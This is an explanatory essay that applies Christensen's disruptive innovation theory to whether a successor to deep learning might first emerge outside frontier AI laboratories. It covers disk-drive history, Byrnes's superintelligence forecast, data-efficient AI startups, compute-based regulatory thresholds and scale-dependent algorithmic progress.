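# Disruptive innovation theory and how a successor to deep learning might first appear

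## What disruptive innovation theory says, and what would count as a successor

Disruptive innovation is a theory about how established companies lose their markets to newcomers. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, introduced it with his colleague Joseph Bower in a 1995 article, *Disruptive Technologies*. He developed it from the history of hard disk drives in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), then extended it with Michael Raynor in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). The core claim is that the product that displaces a leading firm's product often starts out worse by the standards of the leader's customers. The new product survives at first among people the leader neglects, and it improves there until the leader's customers want it too.

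A small group of frontier laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develops the most capable general AI models, and all of them build on deep learning. Some researchers expect another method to take over from it one day. Christensen's theory suggests that this method might first appear in a modest market, perhaps small devices, robots, formal mathematics or very cheap models, where it could earn enough to support itself before it was good at what the laboratories sell. Other people expect the laboratories themselves to find the successor, or expect no successor at all.

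Judging between them requires a fairly exact idea of what Christensen claimed, because people now use the word "disruptive" more loosely than he did. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) counted 66,773 general-interest articles that used the theory's vocabulary between 1993 and 2016, against 133 academic articles in management. They complained that many popular writers apply the term to any startup or technology that might shake up an industry.

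### Two rising lines

The performance that firms offer and the performance that a given group of customers can use both rise over time, but Christensen observed that the first usually rises faster. A typical mainframe computer sold in 1974 came with about 130 megabytes of disk capacity, and this grew by 15 percent a year. The capacity of the average new 14-inch drive, the kind that mainframes used, grew by 22 percent a year. The difference compounded until the drives offered more capacity than the ordinary mainframe needed, and they moved into the market for scientific machines and supercomputers.

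Overshoot is Christensen's term for the point where the product's line has crossed above the customers' line, so that buyers get more than they can use or will pay for. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth* (2002), Christensen and two co-authors advised managers to look for it by checking, one tier of the market at a time, whether customers still pay extra for improvements. If they do, the product has not overshot that tier. Steel buyers in the late 1990s, for example, consistently paid a premium for reliable supply, and online exchanges that offered cheaper steel with less assurance of supply failed to win them over.

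Most innovations push the first line further up. Christensen called these sustaining innovations. They improve a product on the measures that existing customers already value, and they may be small refinements or radical engineering advances. Incumbents, the firms already established in a market, nearly always beat entrants, the firms new to it, at this kind of innovation. A disruptive innovation scores lower on those measures but offers something else, such as small size, low price or convenience. An entrant with such a product therefore needs a foothold, a first group of customers who will take the product as it is.

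There are two kinds of foothold. A low-end foothold consists of existing customers who would accept less for a lower price, like the shoppers who left department stores for discounters to buy paint and kitchen utensils. This works only if the prevailing product is already more than good enough and the entrant can make money at the discount price. A new-market foothold consists of people or uses that nobody served before. In the 1950s, RCA used the new transistor in its existing markets for vacuum-tube products, while Sony sold tinny transistor radios to teenagers whose alternative was no radio. People who had no product before will welcome a simple one, as long as it helps them do something they already wanted to do.

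After gaining a foothold, the entrant moves upmarket. It has the same reason to improve as other companies, since better products sell to more demanding customers at higher margins, and it can borrow sustaining innovations as it improves. Mainstream customers switch once the product does the old job well enough for them, because it also keeps its new advantages.

### From 8-inch to 5.25-inch drives

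Christensen chose disk drives because the industry changed so fast. He built a database of every model that any company introduced from 1975 to 1994 to test the idea that leading firms fail because they eventually can't keep up with relentless technical change, which he called the technology mudslide hypothesis. He concluded that it was wrong. Established firms led every sustaining change, including the hardest. They failed because of a few fairly easy changes, most of which made the drive smaller.

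In 1980 the standard drive in a minicomputer (a machine the size of a desk or cabinet, for a department or laboratory) used 8-inch disks. That year Seagate Technology, then a newcomer, introduced a drive with 5.25-inch disks. Christensen compared typical drives of the two sizes in 1981:

| | 8-inch drive (minicomputers) | 5.25-inch drive (desktop computers) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
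| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

A minicomputer maker would have ruled out the smaller drive at the third row of that table, because Seagate's first models held 5 and 10 megabytes and minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60. The smaller drive was also slower and cost four times as much per megabyte. But it fitted in a desktop personal computer, and its total price was low enough for one. In 1980 it was far from obvious that many people would want a hard drive on a desk. Seagate and the other entrants found the use by trial and error, selling to whoever would buy.

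Once they had found it, the two lines did their work. The capacity that the ordinary desktop buyer wanted grew by about 25 percent a year, and the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives by about 50 percent. Minicomputer requirements were also growing at about 25 percent, so the small drive closed on them too. Its shortfall shrank each year by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.25, or 1.2. In general, if a newcomer starts out short by a factor *k*, and supply and demand grow at annual rates *s* and *d*, then

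years to catch up = ln(*k*) ÷ ln[(1 + *s*) ÷ (1 + *d*)].

Drives starting at 10 megabytes would take about seven and a half years to meet the needs of a customer who initially wants 40, and nearly ten years for one who initially wants 60. This is a rough estimate that assumes constant rates, and the drives would satisfy customers with smaller needs sooner. The time depends heavily on the difference between how fast the newcomer's product improves and how fast customers' needs grow. If the two rates are equal, the product never catches up, however long the newcomer survives in its niche.

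The smaller drives later displaced larger ones in minicomputers and then in mainframes. Two years after the first 5.25-inch drive appeared, entrants made up 80 percent of the firms producing that size. Established firms were about two years behind on average, and by 1985 only half of the 8-inch producers had introduced a 5.25-inch model. Of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, only Micropolis became a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives. All four had been entrants only a few years earlier, when they made the 8-inch drives that would displace 14-inch ones.

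Whether a smaller disk drive was disruptive depended on what the leading firms' customers wanted. When 2.5-inch drives arrived in 1989, a newcomer called Prairietek had the market almost to itself for a few months. Then Conner Peripherals, the leader in 3.5-inch drives, took 95 percent of it within a year, and Prairietek went bankrupt. Conner's customers made laptop computers and wanted lighter, smaller drives, so for Conner the change was sustaining. A similar reduction in size had been disruptive a few years earlier because the leading firms' customers at that time did not care about size.

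### Why well-run firms decline, and two meanings of "unnoticed"

An established firm can study a new technology early and still turn it down, as Seagate did with the 3.5-inch drive. By 1985 Seagate was an incumbent, and the new drive, which the Scottish firm Rodime had developed in 1984, was a threat to it. Seagate's engineers had working prototypes in early 1985, less than a year after Rodime and two years before Conner began to ship in volume. The marketing department showed the prototypes to Seagate's customers, who made full-sized desktop computers. They wanted 40 to 60 megabytes for their next machines, and the prototype held 20 at a higher cost. The programme manager cut his sales forecast and the executives cancelled the project. They had judged Seagate's own market accurately, but Conner sold its drives mainly for portable computers and small desktop machines, and took in $113 million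 in its first year of shipments.

Christensen and colleagues give three reasons why firms behave like this. Managers inside a large company support projects with big markets and identifiable customers, even when their superiors have asked for something else. The company also depends on its present customers for revenue, which limits what it can pursue. Finally, both entrants and incumbents have a financial reason to favor higher-end markets, because entrants gain by moving up and incumbents lose by moving down.

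The 2002 article in MIT Sloan Management Review gives an example of that last reason. A department store earned a gross margin of 40 percent and turned over its stock three times a year, for a yearly return of 120 percent on the money tied up in inventory. Discounters earned only 23 percent but turned over their stock more than five times, so their return was about the same. If the department store had matched the discounters' prices on hardware and toys, it would have earned 23 percent three times a year, or about 70 percent. If it had given the floor space to cosmetics and fashion instead, it could have earned 50 percent three times a year, or 150 percent. It therefore made sense for the department store to give up hardware and toys, and to retreat again each time the discounters advanced.

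A prediction that a successor to deep learning will go "unnoticed" by the large laboratories could mean that nobody there will be aware of it, or that people there will know of it, and perhaps have tried it, but will judge that it does not deserve the staff and computing power. In the overwhelming majority of Christensen's disk-drive cases, incumbents saw the new technology and dismissed it. The theory also leaves some room for incumbents to miss an entrant entirely. Christensen and colleagues write that incumbents "may not even detect" an entrant whose customers had bought nothing before. Christensen and Raynor wrote that incumbents "ignore the attackers" in a new market and "flee the attack" at the low end, which implies that they have seen the low-end attack.

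The two meanings call for different evidence. A laboratory that reads widely and hires from across the field is unlikely to overlook a new method, but this does little to stop it from dismissing one, as Seagate did with the 3.5-inch drive. A published method that the laboratories have tested and set aside does not count as unseen. It could still prove disruptive, as the 3.5-inch drive did, though most dismissed ideas are bad ones. The theory also allows that incumbents can survive disruption, and some have kept their position by setting up a separate unit that was free to pursue the small market on its own terms.

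How often any of this happens is disputed. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), King and Baatartogtokh asked industry experts about 77 of Christensen and Raynor's own examples. They found that seven fitted all four of the theory's main elements.

### What deep learning is

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, which may stand for the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable values, called weights, adds up the results in many different combinations, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. The resulting list of numbers goes to the next layer. A network with many layers is called deep. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights or more.

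Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training begins with more or less random values and a great many examples. For each batch of examples a program runs the network, compares the output with the desired output, and boils the difference down to one number, the error. Then comes the step on which the whole method turns. An algorithm called backpropagation works backward through the layers and calculates, for every single weight, how the error would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

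new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight).

This procedure, called gradient descent, turns a random network into one that recognizes faces or continues a text when it is repeated over enough examples. In the first and longest stage of training a language model, the error measures how badly the network predicted the next fragment of a text. Deep learning means training neural networks of many layers by gradient descent. The definition covers networks built for any purpose, with their layers connected in any way.

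### Three depths of change

The shallowest change is a new architecture, which wires the layers differently but trains them the same way. The transformer is an example. Before 2017, the usual network for language was a recurrent one, which went through a sentence word by word and kept a running summary. In 2017, a group of researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, which computes, for each word, how much every other word in view should influence its interpretation. This operation is called attention. The transformer changed the industry and now underlies most large language models, but it still has many layers trained by gradient descent, so it was a change within deep learning.

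A deeper change would keep the neural network and replace the learning rule. Neuroscientists have described one such rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in living brains. A connection between two neurons grows stronger if the sending neuron tends to fire just before the receiving one, and weaker if it tends to fire just after. Each connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, without a central program that measures overall error or calculates a gradient. If large networks trained this way came to do the work of today's models, they would replace deep learning in the sense used here, even though they would still be neural networks.

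Some methods near this boundary are hard to classify. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, proposed a "forward-forward" algorithm that removes the backward pass. Each layer has its own small objective, which is to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. But each layer is still trained by following a gradient, so under the present definition the algorithm is a new training method within deep learning, though a fairly radical one.

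The deepest change is to a method with no neural network in it. Boosted decision trees are an existing example, and many companies use them on tables of data, such as loan or sales records. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, fitting each to the mistakes left by the earlier ones.

A successor to deep learning must be a different kind of method, and it must take over most of the work that deep learning now does. Boosted trees meet the first condition but are nowhere near the second. Hybrids, which join a neural network to another kind of method, have to be judged by what each part contributes. Suppose a language model proposes steps in a mathematical proof and a conventional program checks them. The checker may be indispensable, but as long as a network trained by gradient descent generates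 the steps, the hybrid adds to deep learning and does not succeed it. A stricter or looser definition would be defensible, but this one has the advantage of not counting a new neural network architecture as a successor.

The theory also fits the question awkwardly. Christensen's disruptive products were technically plain, with off-the-shelf parts in a simpler arrangement. A successor to deep learning would presumably be a major scientific advance, and in his account incumbents have the advantage in hard, expensive advances. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on a new kind of recording head. Of some sixty firms that entered the disk-drive industry between 1982 and 1986, four tried to start with that technology and all four failed. If a new method gave current users of language models better answers from the start, it would be a sustaining innovation in Christensen's sense,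 even if its mathematics were revolutionary, and the theory would predict an advantage for the established laboratories. It would predict an advantage for outsiders only if the method started out worse at what those users want and better at something that few of them yet pay for.

### Where the three views part

People who expect a successor to begin at the margins think a young method will probably lose to a mature one on the laboratories' own tests. In the meantime it will need other uses, such as in battery-powered sensors, robots or proof checkers, or for customers who cannot afford the best model. People who expect the largest laboratories to get there first answer that a research method is unlike a disk drive, because a laboratory can try it without having to sell it first. They add that these laboratories have the researchers and computing power to find out whether a promising small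 result holds up at scale. A third group doubts that there will be a successor, and expects deep learning to absorb whatever is useful in its rivals, as a new architecture, a new training technique or one half of a hybrid.

Some of the disagreement is about whether Christensen's pattern is common enough to base predictions on, and whether a theory about firms and customers applies to methods, which any firm can read about and copy. Some is about history. Speech recognition, translation and computer vision have all changed their dominant method within living memory, which raises the questions of who made each change and where the new method first proved useful. The rest concerns AI today. The marginal view holds only if the leading models exceed some customers' needs or can't serve some uses, and if a challenger improves faster than they do. The second requirement may be harder to meet. Many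 methods beat deep learning on a small problem or a small budget, but that advantage can shrink or grow as both methods get more computation. A challenger whose lead disappears with more computation can survive in a niche for decades without spreading beyond it.

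## The case that a successor will begin at the margins

Frontier laboratories earn their money from language models and compete by improving them. A researcher inside one who wants to try another way of learning has to ask for computing power that would otherwise go into the next language model. The language-model team can point to years of steady gains, while the researcher usually has a small result on a small problem. If the laboratory tries the new method on language, the method does worse. It would probably do worse even if it had more long-run promise, because thousands of people have spent years tuning deep learning, on chips that happen to suit it (the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this hardware advantage the "hardware lottery"). So the laboratory gives the new method little or no computing power.

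A laboratory that always sends its chips where they most improve its current product will keep passing over a method whose benefits lie elsewhere or come later. Seagate shelved its 3.5-inch drive by the same reasoning. The better language models do, the more sensible this choice looks. The news site Transformer interviewed the field's doubters for *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* and still found little hard evidence that making models bigger will soon stop producing worthwhile gains. Someone with no language model to sell has less reason to pass over such a method.

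### Byrnes's brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on the safety of brain-like AI, holds the most radical version of this view. In *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that a small group working on a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, with few resources and almost no warning. He dreads this outcome and hopes that researchers looking for such a method keep failing until somebody knows how to make it safe.

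He assumes that language models will never reach superintelligence. He says he won't argue for this in the essay, though much of the rest depends on it. If language models got there first, a later method would hardly matter.

Byrnes's evidence that another method exists is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to running a company. The design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used the same design to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are only toy models. Byrnes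 infers that the right theory is still missing, since a correct and complete one would run as a program with human abilities.

This is good evidence that a system can learn what people learn from far less data than a language model needs. It is weaker evidence about who will find the method or when, and deep learning might still approximate what the brain does. Nobody knows the cortex's learning rule, so we can't yet tell whether a copy of it would count as a successor in the sense used here, though Byrnes expects it to be very different from deep learning.

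One objection is that somebody would have found such a lucrative method by now. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress. Byrnes concedes that such late, sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 as examples of simple ideas that people took surprisingly long to find.

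Byrnes's claim about computing power is bolder, and he gives little support for it here. He guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need something like one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, even to train from scratch. He refers readers to an earlier post for his reasons, which rest on opinions about what the brain computes. His only evidence here is that transformers and an older type of network follow different curves as they get more computation. That shows that methods differ, but it falls far short of establishing the thousandfold saving he expects over the models of 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandfold saving would reduce the total to about 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, for perhaps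 a couple of weeks. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, that would be about 10²² operations, which is consistent with the saving he expects.

Byrnes argues in more detail that progress would then be fast. He thinks 0 to 30 person-years of research separate a system that seems irrelevant from superintelligence, whereas the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions. A language model becomes useful early because it learns what people already know by imitating their text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into reaching the level of a skilled human, and the same program could then surpass that level with more training. Its developers could also make it larger or faster, or run many copies, and if they got stuck they could consult about 100,000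 neuroscience papers. Byrnes can't see what would keep the system at a middling level for long. He thinks the transition would take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

A detailed comment beneath Byrnes's essay disputes this step. The commenter wrote that a thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that getting from that core to today's systems still took many years. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human players. And developers would probably combine a half-working brain-like method with imitation of human text to get useful results sooner, which would also make the method visible earlier. These are good objections. AlphaZero shows how quickly a finished method can pass human level, but Byrnes's argument depends on the same being true of a method that people are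 still working out.

Byrnes asserts that researchers who play with toy models and publish papers on arXiv and code on GitHub will do the work that leads to a successor. He offers little direct evidence, but the idea follows fairly naturally if training takes little compute. If ten chips are enough, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they knew how, and a frontier laboratory's data centers would give it little advantage in finding the method. If training takes a lot of compute, this part of the argument loses most of its support.

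Byrnes has since adjusted his case. In an interview in early 2026 he said that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated what language models can now do. He also withdrew his prediction that they would "plateau". He now says that they will keep improving but will never match a brain in certain respects, above all in building new ideas on new ideas for months or years. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so it keeps what it has just worked out in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Byrnes doubts that a context window can hold a whole new field of knowledge. He thinks that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years would not invent science as people did.

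Nobody can run that test, but he suggested a more practical one. He expects that a fast language model given a joystick, an oddly shaped robot and a month to practice without reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) would stay bad at moving the robot. He also said experts might dismiss the right idea because a working part of a new kind of AI may do nothing for a language model, just as a spacecraft's heat tile does nothing for an airplane.

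Byrnes's story differs greatly from Christensen's on when the new technology is first sold. Makers of small disk drives had to sell them while the drives were still improving, which gave incumbents some years to respond. Byrnes thinks the new AI will probably reach superintelligence before its developers sell it to anyone. Because training would be cheap, they wouldn't need revenue, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system. He allows that an early version might make money in robotics, but his argument doesn't require a foothold market. His guess at the timing is 5 to 25 years.

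### Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation

Some founders also believe that today's methods lack something basic, though they do not commit to Byrnes's numbers. Aidan Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector started Flapping Airplanes in late 2025 to build AI that learns from much less data. The company estimates that people use data 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more efficiently than current models. Closing that gap might mean replacing gradient descent altogether, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. A method that did so would be a candidate successor. The company raised $180 million in January 2026, when it had eleven staff. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview with two of the founders, reports that they were waiting to seek customers and revenue so they could concentrate on research.

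Learning from little data would matter most where data is scarce, as in robotics or in companies with few records of their own. In Christensen's terms, that would be a new-market foothold; a low-end foothold looks less likely. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* lists cheaper training and use among the company's aims, but Smith suspected in the January interview that data-efficient models might be larger than today's and no cheaper to run.

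On October 21, 2026, Flapping Airplanes announced another $1 billion in a round led by Index Ventures and Lux Capital. EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) attributes the $6 billion valuation, four times January's, to Bloomberg. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, describes the company's technical work on a "megakernel", software that lets a graphics processor train a model, run it and play video games within one application, so that the chip is idle less often. This would be useful to any deep learning company and is not evidence of a new way to learn.

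Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on the economic argument. He spent nearly seven years there and led the work on o1 and o3, models that reason step by step before they answer. He left in January 2026 and later founded Core Automation. He said that OpenAI no longer gave priority to this kind of fundamental research. Citing Wired, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita adds in *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) that he had trouble getting resources for his next projects and disagreed with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the direction of research. Christensen described a similar case in disk drives, where the founders of Conner Peripherals had left Seagate and Miniscribe, both established firms. Tworek was raising money when he gave his account, which suits his pitch, and OpenAI may have been right to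 turn him down. Still, his account fits what the theory would predict, since even a researcher behind some of the company's most successful models could not easily get computing power for something else.

Core Automation wants to build models that need a hundred times less data and keep learning from experience. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, its plans include new learning algorithms and architectures that scale better than transformers. A better architecture would probably be a change within deep learning, while a new learning algorithm could go beyond it. Tworek originally sought $500 million to $1 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the first round at $100 million and the valuation at $1 billion in its profile *Core Automation*. In May 2026 the company was in early talks to raise another $300 million to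 $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion.

Investors are funding startups that seek a successor to deep learning through the early years, when a disk-drive entrant would have relied on sales to makers of desktop computers. This gives the founders time, but investment shows only that someone has hopes for their product. Without sales, they lack the evidence customers would provide that the product, however crude, is already useful for something.

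Companies with this much money and press coverage are easy to notice. GV, which co-led Flapping Airplanes' first funding, is the venture capital arm of Alphabet, the company that owns Google DeepMind. GV's *Better Wings* even advertises that firms which backed the incumbent laboratories are also backing Flapping Airplanes. Nvidia, reportedly an investor in both start-ups, supplies chips to much of the industry. The incumbents could still dismiss what they see, and Tworek's account suggests that OpenAI did roughly that.

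If one of these companies finds the successor, it will have beaten the laboratories while already well known, and Byrnes will have been wrong that the successor would start in obscurity. He has in mind something more like probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI that has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts but is ignored by most people.

### What regulators would miss

Some laws regulate AI models according to how much computation was used to train them. Developers can estimate this amount in advance, and the most capable models have generally needed the most computation. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission also uses 10²³ operations as a rough guide to which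 models are general-purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models above 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A 2023 order by President Biden set a federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The AI that Byrnes describes would fall far below all of these. It would use 2 × 10²² operations, which is one five-hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and one five-thousandth of California's. His ten H100s would have to run at full speed for more than thirty years to reach the EU's threshold and more than three hundred to reach California's.

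The European law partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. But officials would first have to know about the model, and they might have two years or less. Byrnes thinks governments would gain only a little from knowing where every giant data center is and what code it runs. He thinks they would need to regulate small experiments and published papers, which he considers too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help the researchers he fears, who can present their own work as the safer alternative.

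The consequences are less clear if the founders are right and Byrnes is wrong about cheap training, because a method can learn from less data without using less computation. For today's language models, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments.

If a company cut the data a hundredfold and kept the same number of weights, a run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to 10²⁴, below both the European and the Californian thresholds. If the model also had to be ten times larger, which would fit Smith's suspicion about size, the total would be 10²⁵, at the European threshold. A new learning method might also do so much more work on each example that it saved no computation. The commenter who answered Byrnes expects the first powerful version of even a brain-like system to be inefficient and to need a very large cluster of chips. Few groups besides the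 big laboratories have such clusters, and regulators can find them.

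## The case that the largest laboratories will get there first

A laboratory can lead a change of method without having the original idea. An academic might publish a new way to train machines, and OpenAI or Google DeepMind might be the first to use it to build a system that does most of what language models do. The laboratory would then have got there first in the sense that matters to customers and regulators. The claim that the largest laboratories will do this is weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that they will have better ideas than everyone else.

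### Worse versions usually come first

Paul Christiano, whose objection Byrnes tries to answer, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one will already transform the world. He was writing about how suddenly AI would change the economy, but his argument also supports the case that the largest laboratories will get there first. If a new method is useful for some years before it is dominant, a rich company has time to copy it or buy the firm behind it.

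Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, expects a sudden jump. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later argued about airplanes. Ajeya Cotra, summarizing Christiano's view, said that the first flight at Kitty Hawk was a real first but had little immediate effect on travel, and that new things start as poor prototypes and change the world after a lot of investment. She said Christiano expected smooth progress only in quantities that many people are working to improve, such as the cost of traveling a mile. Almost nobody had been working on how high people could fly, so a jump there was not surprising.

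Carl Shulman, another participant, gave a statistical reason. Thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, and their separate advances tend to average out. He said a hugely powerful algorithm with no "crappier predecessors" would be a "separate, additional miracle", arriving just when AI was already speeding up for other reasons.

Yudkowsky accepted that people can always find a forerunner afterward, but he denied that the forerunner must have mattered. He argued that the worse version is often not the one that persuades a board to spend $100 million on scaling up. He asked which earlier paper had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led to a currency with a tenth of its transactions. He also noted that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as people but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano argued in his essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees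 for usefulness, whereas engineers will select AI for it. Yudkowsky still thought the human case showed that a small change of design can bring many abilities at once.

Bitcoin is also one of Byrnes's examples of a rare late breakthrough, and he says nuclear chain reactions are arguably another. Some of his other examples, such as better suitcases, are weak because probably few people were working on them full time. But few people work on any one alternative to deep learning either, so a jump is more likely there than in language models.

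The historical record favors Christiano over Byrnes, but it doesn't answer Christensen's argument. The small disk drives he studied were also worse forerunners, and they were openly on sale for years. If a successor to deep learning has visible forerunners, the largest laboratories will probably know about it, but they may still turn it down, as Seagate did with those drives.

### Who gains most from a cheaper method

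Byrnes expects cheap training to take away most of the laboratories' advantage. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, who have studied how AI capabilities spread, distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets people who could already afford it reach a higher level with the same computing power.

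If a new method needs a tenth of the computation for any given result, a startup that can run 10²³ operations gets what used to take 10²⁴, and a laboratory that can run 10²⁶ gets what used to take 10²⁷. The startup can now match older and smaller models that were previously out of its reach, but the laboratory still has a thousand times as much computation.

The laboratory keeps this lead only if it learns the method in time and its extra computation is still useful. If a small group reached superintelligence as fast as Byrnes expects, a laboratory that copied the method a year later might be too late. But he also expects researchers to publish their work as they go. A laboratory could read the same papers and train thousands of versions while the small group trained one. To stay ahead, the small group would need to keep the last step secret or complete it very quickly.

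### Gains that grow with compute

In language models, the most important improvements seem to have been scale-dependent, saving more computation at larger sizes, unlike the savings described so far, which were the same at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training a language model to a given standard took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

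Researchers trained small networks on web text and measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method needs to match the new one. Most of the changes they tested individually, such as a different way of choosing the steps in gradient descent, gave less than a twofold gain. Making all the tested changes to an older kind of network, including the switch to a transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

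They then trained three kinds of network at many sizes, up to 29 million weights. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent design before the transformer. The others were a transformer with early-style parts and a modern one. From each error they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted a curve to the rest, where *C* is the number of operations used in training:

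modern transformer: 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The exponent sets how fast the error falls as computation grows. The early-style transformer had an exponent of −0.089, so refinements after 2017 hardly changed the exponent, while the switch from the LSTM changed it a lot. To reach a remaining error of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the estimated gap is about 77 times. These curves imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

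The other scale-dependent gain came from how developers split their computation between more weights and more text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into weights. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that weights and text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Extending their curves to the same level, they get a factor of 352 for the switch to transformers and 2.6 for all the gains that don't depend on scale. The combined factor is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

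A developer with few chips would have gained far less from better algorithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade or so of algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20, while ten years of improvement in chips at the pace of Moore's law would be worth a factor of 32. In that respect, the biggest spenders got most of the benefit of the field's ideas, including published ones.

The large totals are uncertain because they extend the curves to thousands of times more computation than the experiments used. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held to the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations. Engineers have also spent far less time learning to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, may widen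 it. Gundlach and colleagues give them a fixed factor of two, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which their advantage grows with computation. All of these are changes within deep learning, and nobody has comparable curves for a successor.

### Where two curves cross

The transformer was ahead of the LSTM even at small scales. The curves fitted to the two cross near 10¹³ operations, which is far below the range of the experiments and takes a single graphics chip about a second. A small group comparing the two could therefore have seen that the transformer was better, though not how much better it would become.

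A method that did worse at small sizes and better at large ones would be much harder for a small group to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility. In an invented example, the old method has an error of *C*^(−0.05) and the new one has an error of 1.5 × *C*^(−0.07), where *C* is computation in arbitrary units. The new method starts with 50% more error at *C* = 1, but its error falls faster. The curves cross where *C*^(0.02) = 1.5, which gives *C* = 1.5⁵⁰, or about 6.4 × 10⁸.

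| Units of computation | Error, old method | Error, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10⁶ | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 6.4 × 10⁸ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10¹² | 0.25 | 0.22 |

A group with a million units of computation would find the new method 14 percent worse than the old one and would probably reject it. A laboratory with a trillion units would find it 14 percent better, and the old method would need about 19 times as much computation to match it.

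A careful small group could avoid the mistake by testing at two sizes. Between ten thousand units and a million, the new method's disadvantage shrinks from 25 percent to 14 percent, which suggests that the curves will cross. Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer in three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. So university researchers can detect a steeper curve without a frontier laboratory's cluster, at least when they know where to look. But small runs can also mislead people with plenty of computing power. OpenAI's 2020 recommendation was wrong partly because the team based it on models that were too small.

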